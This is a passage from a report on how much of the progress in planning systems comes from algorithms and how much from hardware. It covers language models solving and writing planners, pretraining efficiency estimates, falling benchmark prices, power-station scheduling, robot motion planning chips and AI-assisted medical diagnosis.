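The models did best in domains where repeating one routine solves every problem. In the blocks problems, Gemini often took all the stacks apart and then built the goal, which wastes moves but requires almost no search. Sokoban has no such routine, and one bad push can make a problem unsolvable. No model solved more than 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Some of the models' success therefore comes from knowing or working out a method for the domain, which a general planner does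 not try to do.

The two sides also used very different amounts of computing. The planners ran on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. It uses about 37 billion of those parameters for each *token*, a word or part of a word, which takes roughly 74 billion arithmetic operations. An answer of 20,000 tokens therefore takes about 1.5 quadrillion operations. That is about 80 times the 18 trillion that a processor core performs in half an hour at 10 billion operations a second. The comparison is rough because the operations are of different kinds, and it assumes the full half hour, although the planners typically needed only seconds for a problem.

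Scorpion Maidu would need only 12 more solutions, or 3% of the test, to overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro. With ten times as much time, LAMA would solve an estimated additional 11% of all tasks, as described in the chapter on classical planners. With equal computing power and enough memory, the classical planners would probably still have led. They also keep a clear advantage at finding a shortest plan, because a language model cannot guarantee that no shorter plan exists. However, developers have released much stronger models since Corrêa and colleagues ran these tests.

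Tests without tools measure only the model's own planning. In ordinary use, a model could write a search program or run the planner LAMA, so the same model may plan much better with tools.

### Reasoning as a form of search

A language model performs roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. If it writes a plan straight away, it can do little computation per action, and it cannot take an action back. A *reasoning model* first writes a long working text. For the van in the first chapter, it might write a plan that loads one parcel and drives to the clinic, find that the other parcel is still at the depot, and start again by loading both. The text records states and abandoned attempts, as a search tree does in a classical planner. The computation used to write it is *test-time compute*, which happens while the model is making a decision rather than during training.

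This search is less systematic than A\*. The model may fail to recognize a state it has already visited, get a parcel's location wrong, or stop before trying every option. But it considers few options because it has learned to predict which ones are promising, much as a policy network does in Monte Carlo tree search. Developers improve this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Corrêa and colleagues think such training probably explains why GPT-5 solved 205 problems and GPT-4.1 solved only 20.

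A user can also spend test-time compute on several separate attempts and let a program check them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a planning problem on each attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct plan, and 22 give 90%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching 90% takes 2,302 attempts. Repeated sampling suits planning because checking a plan is easy. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but in practice a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

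The evidence on how much longer reasoning helps is patchy. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated far more reasoning for the problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, but still solved 14 fewer. The longer reasoning made up for only some of the missing information.

The earlier study by Corrêa and colleagues, in which models wrote heuristics for a planner instead of plans, allows a more direct comparison. Heuristics by DeepSeek-V3 solved 283 of 720 problems. Those by DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with additional training in reasoning, solved 373, at about 24 times the price per heuristic. More attempts by a cheaper model could not have produced the same gain, since with Gemini 2.0 Flash most of the benefit came from the first five attempts per domain, and raising the number from 25 to 100 in the two most promising domains hardly helped. Reasoning did not always help as much as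 it did for DeepSeek. Heuristics by the version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before answering solved 305 problems, compared with 296 for the ordinary version.

The models in these comparisons differ in training as well as in the length of their reasoning. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) kept the models fixed and varied only the reasoning effort. Going from no reasoning to medium effort raised the cost of a run from about $16 to $33. The share of programs that worked at the first attempt rose from 73% to 83%, but the working programs were no better.

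None of these studies tested one model at a series of fixed reasoning budgets on the same planning problems. There is no table for language-model planning like Braun's for chess, which shows how many points each tenfold increase in search adds.

More reasoning can also replace some training. In a 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found that moving from conventional to reasoning models helps about as much as using ten times the compute in *pretraining*, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. As with the Hex programs in the previous chapter, the better choice depends on how often people use the model. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining takes 10²⁵ operations and that reasoning adds 10,000 tokens to each answer, at 10¹¹ operations per token. Ten times as much pretraining would take an extra 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so reasoning would use less compute in total until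 the model had given 90 billion answers. A model with ten times the training compute would normally also be larger and need more operations per token, which favours reasoning further.

### How much compute a better method saves

Most attempts to separate the effects of algorithms and hardware in language models concern pretraining. Researchers express the result as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute an older method needs to match a newer one. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain accuracy and the new one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10.

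Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They found that algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in training runs grew by a factor of about 10 million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 38% of the combined improvement and compute for 62%.

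Much of the growth in compute came from higher spending. At the recent rates in the first chapter, cheaper computing explains only about a fifth of that growth. If the same share held for the earlier period, hardware would account for about 14% of the total, spending for 48% and algorithms for 38%.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for the important changes they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

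Their explanation for the missing factor of roughly 290 is that some gains grow with scale. A model's error, beyond a minimum that no model can avoid, typically falls as a power of training compute *C*. If the error is proportional to *C*^(−α) for the old method and *C*^(−α′) for the new one, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

*C*^(1 − α/α′).

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with scale if the new method has the larger exponent. With exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.2.

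Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with scale. An LSTM, the standard design before 2017, processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens, while a transformer can use every earlier token directly. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy accuracy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Newer transformer components gave about the same gain at every scale tested.

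A second scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. An influential 2020 rule put too much into network size. A 2022 study, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, found that the two should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed a factor of 3.7 in 2023. Changes other than the two scale-dependent ones contributed a factor of 2.6, and all the changes together multiply to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

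These results give a rough version of the four-cell table for language models. The table shows how much compute a modern method would need to match each combination. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithms could be as low as 20.

| | Training with 10¹⁶ operations | Training with 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| **Modern methods** | 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10²² |

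The additional compute improves the LSTM's performance by the equivalent of a factor of 7,700, or 52% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. With modern methods, it improves performance by the equivalent of a factor of 1.3 million, or 82%. Most of the algorithmic gain appears only when compute grows too, as with alpha-beta pruning in chess. For small models, algorithms have improved less than hardware, assuming the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's Law implies over ten years.

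The choice of reference method matters just as much. The measured rate of algorithmic improvement across a series of increasingly large transformers of a recent type is 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but zero after the first model when they are compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage stays constant at twofold.

### Doubts about these estimates

The large-scale LSTM result in the table is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents make a large difference. The total gain in the ICML 2026 abstract was 6,930, about twice the figure in the current version of the paper. LSTMs might also have improved if researchers had spent as many years learning how to train large ones as they spent on transformers.

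The 22,000-fold figure has a different weakness, which is that Ho and colleagues assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The companies with the largest computers may also have had the best algorithms and data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these advantages. Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting bias could go in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho, writing in a newsletter from Epoch AI, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

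Ho's best guess is nevertheless that the training compute needed for a given capability has recently fallen tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes data and reasoning training, which the 2024 study did not fully cover. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates a factor of about six. The error bars on published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1 to 300 a year, so little can be concluded from these figures except that progress is fast.

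Ho is suspicious of the higher rates. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks have broadly similar designs.

Better data may explain part of the discrepancy. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress that compute does not explain, usually called "algorithmic progress", comes from cleaner or more useful training text. To test this idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a typical model design and a typical public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12 and better model designs a gain of 3.7.

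Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and model design are mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. Independent gains would multiply to a 44-fold improvement in efficiency, but changing both the data and the design improved it 15-fold over six years, or by a factor of 1.57 a year.

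The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the balance may be different for leading models. A small network has little room for useless text, so filtering the training text helps it more. Many changes in model design were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and that benefit cannot be measured in small runs.

Better data can also take extra computing to produce. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called *distillation*. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, just as the speed of Stockfish's neural network excludes the searches used to generate its training data.

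For planning, a bigger gap is that neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on planning problems is probably one of those gains, and no one has measured how much of it came from better training methods and how much from more compute.

### The falling price of a score

Prices give another measure of progress, one that includes reasoning. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought*, dates this trend from 2023.

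At the 49% annual growth in chip performance per dollar given in the first chapter, hardware explains only about a sixth of the decline on a logarithmic scale. The rest includes better algorithms, but also smaller models trained for longer and competition that lowers profit margins.

In the most extreme cases, the price of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about $0.30 a question. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

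Other estimates vary widely with the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the usual decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites a study in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. A steep decline on one test therefore does not imply that planning has become cheaper at the same rate, and the comparison with LAMA did not measure the cost per solved problem.

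### Planning programs written by models

A language model can also write part of a planner once, and the planner then runs on an ordinary processor. In their heuristics study, Corrêa and colleagues gave a model the description of a domain, two sample problems and example heuristics for other domains. The model wrote 25 different heuristics in Python. The researchers tried each on training problems and used the best one for the domain in a greedy best-first search on larger problems.

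Mistakes in such a heuristic can slow the search or keep it from finishing in time, but they cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself applies the rules of the domain. The test used 90 problems from each of the eight domains also used in the later study of direct planning.

| Heuristic | Planner | Problems solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind search) | Python | 120 |
| Fast Forward | Python | 243 |
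| Fast Forward | C++ | 295 |
| Best standard heuristic | C++ | 324 |
| Best heuristic from conventional machine learning | C++ | 371 |
| DeepSeek-R1's heuristics | Python | 373 |

Programs in C++ run much faster than programs in Python, so moving Fast Forward's heuristic from the Python planner to the C++ planner is somewhat like running it on a faster computer. That move added 52 solutions, while replacing the heuristic with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics in the Python planner added 130. The researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1's heuristics in a C++ planner.

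DeepSeek-R1 wrote a separate heuristic for each domain, whereas the standard heuristics have to work in every domain, so the fairer comparison is with the machine-learning method, which also specialises and solved almost the same number of problems. DeepSeek-R1 may have had some help from published work on these well-known domains, but it needed no solved examples from them. All the paper's experiments with language models cost only about $7 in total.

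In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once. In Fast Forward's relaxation a used spanner stays usable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. The heuristic therefore doesn't guide the search to pick up the others before the worker has passed them and can't go back. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners. It solved 70 of the 90 problems, while every standard heuristic solved 30.

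Both studies by Corrêa and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1. The model solved 44% of the problems when it wrote plans directly, while a planner using heuristics written by the model solved 52% of similar problems. Writing the heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, regardless of how many problems the planner then had to solve. In Childsnack, however, the model solved 73% of the problems directly and only 24% through its heuristic.

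Gestrin and Seipp gave language models the harder task of writing a heuristic for any domain. In each round of their evolutionary method, a program selected an existing heuristic, prompted one of three language models to improve its code, and tested the result on 100 training problems from ten domains. To preserve variety, the program grouped heuristics by accuracy and speed, and a new heuristic could replace only a weaker one in the same group. Each run lasted 320 rounds.

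The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 problems from domains not used during evolution. In the same C++ planner with the same search, the best of 19 existing heuristics solved 352 and Fast Forward's solved 350. Surprisingly, the evolved heuristic came from a run that started with blind search rather than Fast Forward. The models had evidently memorised Fast Forward's method, since they reproduced it without being given the code. They then added two corrections.

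The first correction adds a penalty whenever several actions in the relaxed plan change the same thing, such as the van's position. The second adds an estimate of the remaining work for each goal not yet reached. On the van problem from the first chapter, the two heuristics rate the possible first steps as follows.

| State | Fast Forward | Evolved heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 17 |
| After loading a parcel | 5 | 13 |
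| After driving to the clinic empty | 6 | 18 |

The evolved heuristic's values are useless as estimates of the distance to the goal, but a greedy search only compares them with each other. Fast Forward scores driving off empty as no worse than staying at the start, while the evolved heuristic scores it as worse.

The lead of 16 problems is less convincing than it looks, because Gestrin and Seipp ran the evolution 18 times and chose which heuristics to highlight by their scores on the test problems, which favours heuristics that did well by chance. The best heuristic from the runs that started with Fast Forward only tied with the strongest existing heuristic, at 352 problems solved. Differences in the planner and machine can also change the total by more than 16 problems. Fast Forward's heuristic solved 295 problems in the C++ planner of the earlier study and 350 in this one, apparently on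 the same test set, so the totals of 373 and 368 from the two studies do not show which approach is better.

The evolved heuristic is a short C++ program, and a computer from 2000 could run it on any problem that fits in its memory. In a test like the planner museum, its whole advantage would count as algorithmic progress. But finding the heuristic took thousands of calls to models that run on modern graphics processors, so better hardware can now improve classical planning even when the planner's own machine is no faster.

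Shortest-plan problems are harder to automate in this way, because A\* needs a heuristic that never overestimates. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, solved this by limiting the model's role. For each domain, the model wrote a program that selects parts of a problem, and the planner then calculated exact distances for those parts, as Korf's program did for Rubik's Cube. Dividing each action's cost among the parts ensured that the distances never added up to more than the true distance, whichever parts the program selected.

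The model's programs solved 61 of 210 test problems. Two conventional methods, which systematically try small combinations of facts, solved 75 and 74. Random selections of the same size solved 41, so the model had found useful structure. Its programs did at least as well as the best conventional method in five of the seven domains, but they usually solved at most one more problem.

The whole deficit comes from Miconic, a domain about lift passengers, where the model's program solved 4 problems and the best conventional method solved 20. Combinations of three facts capture most of what matters in Miconic, but the model selected larger ones that left too much out. Without Miconic, the model's programs lead by 57 to 55, but excluding their worst domain after seeing the results biases the comparison in their favour. Across the 40 problems that all the methods in one comparison solved, the model's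 programs used 1,230 combinations in total, compared with 49,157 for the best conventional method. With fewer combinations, they guided the search less accurately but usually finished sooner, because looking up an estimate took less time.

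## Whether faster planning has meant better decisions in use

Benchmarks measure seconds and solved problems, but people who use planners want cheaper electricity, a robot arm that completes its movement, or a correct diagnosis. A faster planner improves those results only if planning was limiting them. Planning was at least part of the limit in electricity markets. It was also the bottleneck for robot arms at first, but something else soon became the bottleneck. In medical diagnosis, computing speed was probably never the main limit.

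### Scheduling power stations

A grid operator decides which power stations will run in each hour of the next day, a task called the *unit commitment* problem. Many stations cannot run below a certain output, cost money just to keep running, and must stay on for several hours once started. Even three stations have 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, on-off schedules over 24 hours.

A made-up example with a single hour shows the difficulty. Demand is 120 megawatts, and the operator can choose from three stations.

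| Station | Output when running | Fixed cost of running | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to 100 MW | $1,000 | $20 |
| B | 40 to 100 MW | $500 | $30 |
| C | 0 to 30 MW | None | $60 |

The cheapest schedule runs A at 100 megawatts and C at 20, for $4,200. Running A and B costs $4,300, even though B's fuel is half the price of C's, because B has a fixed cost and cannot produce less than 40 megawatts.

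Operators used to solve this problem with *Lagrangian relaxation*, which replaces the requirement to meet demand with a price for electricity. The program works out the most profitable schedule for each station separately, which is easy, then raises the price if total output is too low and lowers it if output is too high. In the example, station A is worth running at $30 per megawatt-hour or more, B at $35 and C at $60. Below $35 the stations produce at most 100 megawatts, and above it at least 200, so no price produces the required 120. The program then needs a rule of thumb to repair the schedule. If it keeps A and B on and reduces their output, the schedule costs 2.4% more than necessary.

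An integer program keeps the demand requirement, so branch and bound can compare the on-off combinations directly. According to Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, Lagrangian relaxation was the only practical method for a whole market for a long time, until better computers and algorithms made integer programming feasible. Koch and colleagues also measured large gains from both.

PJM, originally the grid of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, was the first US operator to switch, in 2005. *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson) puts the savings from the US transition at $5 billion a year, citing O'Neill (2017). That is about an eighth of a cent for each of the roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours the country uses annually.

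Any such figure depends on a comparison with schedules that operators never used. Running both methods on the same day's offers would isolate the solver's effect, whereas comparing the years before and after the switch would also include the effects of changes in fuel prices, power stations and market rules. The $5 billion is therefore good evidence that the switch mattered, but only a rough measure of what faster solving was worth.

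Much of the benefit probably came from a more realistic model. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott explain in *A Mixed Integer Programming Solution for Market Clearing and Reliability Analysis* that the old method had been adequate for PJM's original market. As the market grew, PJM wanted more flexibility in representing transmission limits. It also needed a better model of combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from gas turbines to drive a steam turbine and so can run in several configurations. An integer program can include a limit shared by several stations as another constraint, while Lagrangian relaxation needs a separate price to adjust for each such limit.

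Adoption took time. PJM began discussing the switch with its software suppliers in late 2002, more than two years before making it. Ireland's market operator was still consulting on the choice between the two methods in March 2011 (SEMO, *Solver Choice in the SEM*, 2011).

Even a perfect solver would depend on forecasts of demand and wind, and on generators' offers that may not reflect their true costs. Sioshansi and colleagues point out that schedules with similar total costs can give individual stations very different profits. In the example, a solver that accepts any schedule within 3% of the best could run either B or C alongside A. The choice barely changes the total cost but matters a great deal to the owners of B and C. More computing can narrow the 3% tolerance, but it cannot ensure a fair division of profits, because the solver minimises only total cost.

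### Finding a path for a robot arm

A robot arm's *configuration* is the list of its joint angles. For an arm with seven joints, a grid with 100 values per joint would have 10¹⁴ points. *Sampling-based planners* avoid the grid by choosing configurations at random and discarding those in which the arm hits something. They link nearby configurations with straight movements, check these for collisions too, and search the resulting network for a route. A planner can reuse this network, called a *probabilistic roadmap*, for many routes. The common method RRT-Connect instead grows one tree from the start and another from the goal until they meet.

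Collision checking can take up to 99% of the computing time in motion planning, so it is the obvious part to speed up. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) uses vector instructions to check eight configurations at once. It spaces the eight evenly along a movement, checks them, then shifts them all slightly and repeats.

Suppose a movement consists of 64 configurations, numbered 0 to 63, and the arm hits a shelf in configurations 30 to 40. A planner that checks them in order finds the collision on its 31st check. Checking every eighth configuration first finds it on the fifth check, at number 32, and vector instructions combine those five checks into one step. In this case, the better order makes finding the collision about 6 times faster, and the vector instructions make it another 5 times faster.

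Thomason and colleagues also generated code that was specialised for each robot and left out unnecessary calculations, and they represented the robot's shape with spheres. They compared their planner, VAMP, with a version of RRT-Connect from standard robotics software. The table shows average planning times in milliseconds.

| Robot | Standard planner, desktop | VAMP, small 7-watt board | VAMP, same desktop |
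|---|---|---|---|
| Panda (7 joints) | 23.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Fetch (8 joints) | 789 | 28 | 6.3 |
| Baxter (14 joints, two arms) | 669 | 33 | 6.7 |

On the same desktop, VAMP was 100 to 235 times as fast as the standard planner. All of that is an algorithmic gain in this report's sense, although it depends on vector units that had been in desktop processors for about a decade. Those units process eight numbers at once, which can directly account for at most a factor of 8. VAMP on the small board was 21 to 34 times as fast as the standard planner on the desktop. VAMP itself ran only 4 to 7 times as fast on the desktop as on the board.

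### A circuit for one robot

In *The Microarchitecture of a Real-Time Robot Motion Planning Accelerator*, Murray, Floyd-Jones and colleagues built a custom circuit for collision checking and separated its effect from that of their new algorithm. They first tried to speed up the conventional method, which represents the arm and the obstacles as meshes of triangles and tests whether any intersect. Even a simplified test of two triangles required 114 multiplications, and their programmable chip could hold at most a few tens of test units.

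They then changed the algorithm. Before the robot starts work, a program builds a roadmap and divides the space above the table into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of boxes. For each movement in the roadmap, it records every box that the arm would pass through. When the cameras detect an obstacle in a box, the planner only has to look up which movements pass through that box. The custom chip has a separate circuit for each movement, so it can check them all at once.

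| | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor | Custom circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional planner** | 815 ms | Hundreds of ms (earlier work) | Impractical |
| **Precomputed collisions** | 10 ms | 1.6 ms | 0.65 ms |

The redesign made planning about 80 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and the custom circuit made it another 15 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the redesign accounts for 62% of the total gain. That share may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the new software carefully and ran it on 16 threads, while the conventional planner came from a general robotics package. But the custom circuit would have been of little use without the new algorithm, so part of its 15-fold gain depends on the algorithm too. The times exclude preparation, which took about 45 minutes for the collision data and several hours for choosing the most useful movements.

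The chip checked for collisions about 600 times as fast as the ordinary processor, but planning as a whole was only 15 times as fast because other steps now took most of the time. In a companion paper, *Robot Motion Planning on a Chip*, Murray, Floyd-Jones and colleagues found that searching the roadmap and communicating with the chip took 87% of the remaining time.

The robot's cameras delivered 30 images a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. The new algorithm took 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so it could finish a plan before the next image arrived. A robot that plans once per image would gain little from the custom chip's extra speed, though it might benefit from the lower power use. The chip's whole board drew at most 15 watts, while the graphics processor was rated at 225.

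More speed is useful if each decision requires many plans. *Accelerated Motion Planning Through Hardware/Software Co-Design* (Murray, 2019) reports later chips that plan in under 3 microseconds and suggests using them to plan for several robots or to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings.

The fixed roadmap also has drawbacks. The planner treats a whole box as blocked if an obstacle occupies any part of it, so it sometimes fails to find a path that exists, though it still solved more than 98% of the test problems. If the arm picks up something much larger than its gripper, the stored collision data no longer apply. In 2016 the researchers noted that nearly all industrial arms with many joints worked in places where every object was always in exactly the same spot. Those arms did not need to plan while working, so a faster planner would not have helped them.

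### From a path to a movement

A good robot movement must avoid collisions, be smooth and stay within the limits of the motors. *cuRobo* (Sundaralingam, Hari and colleagues, 2023) used a graphics processor to improve many candidate movements in parallel and keep the best. On 2,600 test problems, its average planning time was 0.05 seconds, compared with 2.95 seconds for a conventional optimiser on an ordinary processor.

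That 60-fold speedup combines a new method with a different chip, and the researchers did not run the new method on an ordinary processor. They did run both planners on a small robot computer limited to 15 watts, where cuRobo took 0.48 seconds, about a sixth of the time the conventional planner took on the desktop.

The movements became only a little faster, taking 1.59 seconds on average instead of 1.96. The total time for planning and moving fell by two-thirds, from 4.91 seconds to 1.64. Eliminating the remaining planning time would shorten that total by only another 3%. Another method moved the arm in 1.25 seconds, but with 12 times as much *jerk* (sudden change in acceleration), which can make a real arm hard to control.

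Tests of a later version show how much the planner's model of the robot matters. In *cuRoboV2*, Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026) checked whether the motors were strong enough to carry out the planned movements with a 3-kilogram load. The original cuRobo, which ignores this limit, produced a workable plan for 77% of the problems, and two versions of VAMP did so for 72% to 75%. Adding the motor limits to cuRobo raised its success rate to 97%. The new version, which also describes movements as smooth curves, reached 99.7%.

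The improved planner was slower than the original, at 48 milliseconds compared with 36 at the 75th percentile, but fast hardware and code made the better model practical. The new code for calculating the forces on the joints was 14 times as fast as a general physics simulator's on the same graphics processor. The success rates come from calculations, not from 2,600 movements of a real arm, and cuRobo is a project of Nvidia, which sells graphics processors. The later *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) combines limits on motor force with planning how to grasp an object, on a single graphics processor.

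### Choosing medical tests

Diagnosis is also a planning problem when a doctor has to decide what to ask or test next. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, a $50 blood test identifies the right one 90% of the time, and a $3,000 scan does so 95% of the time. Whether the scan is worth another $2,950 depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis would be. People have to make that judgement before any planner can choose well.

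Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors. The panel proposes and debates diagnoses, weighs the expected value of each test against its cost, and checks its conclusion. In the simulation, the system starts with limited information about a patient and must request the rest.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) announced a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science* that October. The study's hardest test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news site iNews24 that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, while doctors diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

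These scores do not show how much the panel contributed, because the language model might have done well without it. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), compares MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 used alone.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

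The panel's cheaper setting kept the same accuracy and cut the cost of tests by 69%. Its more accurate setting reduced wrong diagnoses by about a third at a slightly lower cost. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. Most of the lead over doctors still came from the underlying model. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced the preprint, gave the system's accuracy as more than four times that of experienced physicians. That puts the physicians at about 20%, far below o3 alone.

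The panel is an improvement in method, like the search programs around language models in the previous chapter, but the gain is not purely algorithmic, because a simulated debate probably takes more computing than a single model working alone. The costs in the table cover medical tests and leave out computing. On a faster chip, the same system would reach the same diagnosis sooner. The diagnosis could improve only if the developers used the extra speed to run a larger model or a longer discussion.

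The comparison with doctors also has limits. Park cites the news site TechCrunch's criticism that the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners, while specialists or whole teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. The journal's cases are unusual by design, and a model may have seen some of them in training. The emergency cases, where the system's lead over doctors was smaller, are probably a better guide to everyday practice.

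Lower estimated test costs may not lower hospital bills. The simulation did not establish any effect on patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). With real patients, tests take time, records can be wrong, and a doctor who distrusts the system may order the expensive scan anyway. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering the emergency department and other hospital care.

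## What the evidence implies for future planning systems

If faster hardware helps produce better algorithms, slower hardware growth will also slow algorithmic progress. The simplest forecast for planning systems would then be too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate while hardware growth slows.

### Whether hardware drives algorithms

Hardware could drive progress in algorithms in two ways. Faster machines let researchers test more ideas, so they find the good ones sooner. They also make it practical to use known methods that had too much overhead for smaller computers. Either explanation would help account for why chip companies and small groups of programmers, which work very differently, have made surprisingly similar contributions, broadly speaking, to progress in chess and integer programming.

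In Hippke's tests, a chess program from 2016 reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 1990s desktop, so overhead was not the main obstacle in chess. But Stockfish's developers used modern machines to find their improvements. They test changes in huge numbers of games, which would have taken far longer on 1990s computers.

Testing chess engines by having them play games does not depend on single-core speed, since each core can play its own game. That may be why chess algorithms kept improving after processors stopped speeding up. Hippke reports a 32-fold algorithmic gain between 2013 and 2021, or 54% a year, while single-task speed grew by at most 17% a year.

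Language models depend on hardware more directly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the findings of Gundlach and colleagues to consider what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. Between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew, better methods made training about 21,400 times as efficient. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

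Even this comparison may understate the role of hardware. It uses a constant twofold gain for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their network for each token. Two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute.

Forethought argues that larger experiments also make good methods easier to discover. At 10¹⁵ operations, a transformer is about six times as efficient as an LSTM, and a researcher could miss that advantage if the LSTM had better settings. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient, so any researcher would notice the advantage.

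If this is right, algorithmic progress in language models will slow when compute grows more slowly, and a cap on the size of training runs would slow it more than earlier estimates implied. But past progress becomes a weaker guide to future progress, because methods that nobody can test today may turn out to be valuable at larger scales. The effect on other planners depends on the method. Alpha-beta pruning helps more on a faster machine, while a fixed heuristic reduces the search by about the same factor at any depth.

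### A decade of slower hardware

Throughput on standard processors has doubled about every four years since 2015, compared with every two years in the decade before. The table projects the effect on a chess program over ten years. The projection assumes that the program can use all the extra speed, that its owner's budget stays the same, and that each doubling adds 70 rating points, which is close to the long-run estimates for chess.

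| Hardware doubles every | Speedup after ten years | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32-fold | 350 points |
| 4 years | 5.7-fold | 175 points |
| 8 years | 2.4-fold | 88 points |

The last row is roughly the recent trend for a program that runs on a single core.

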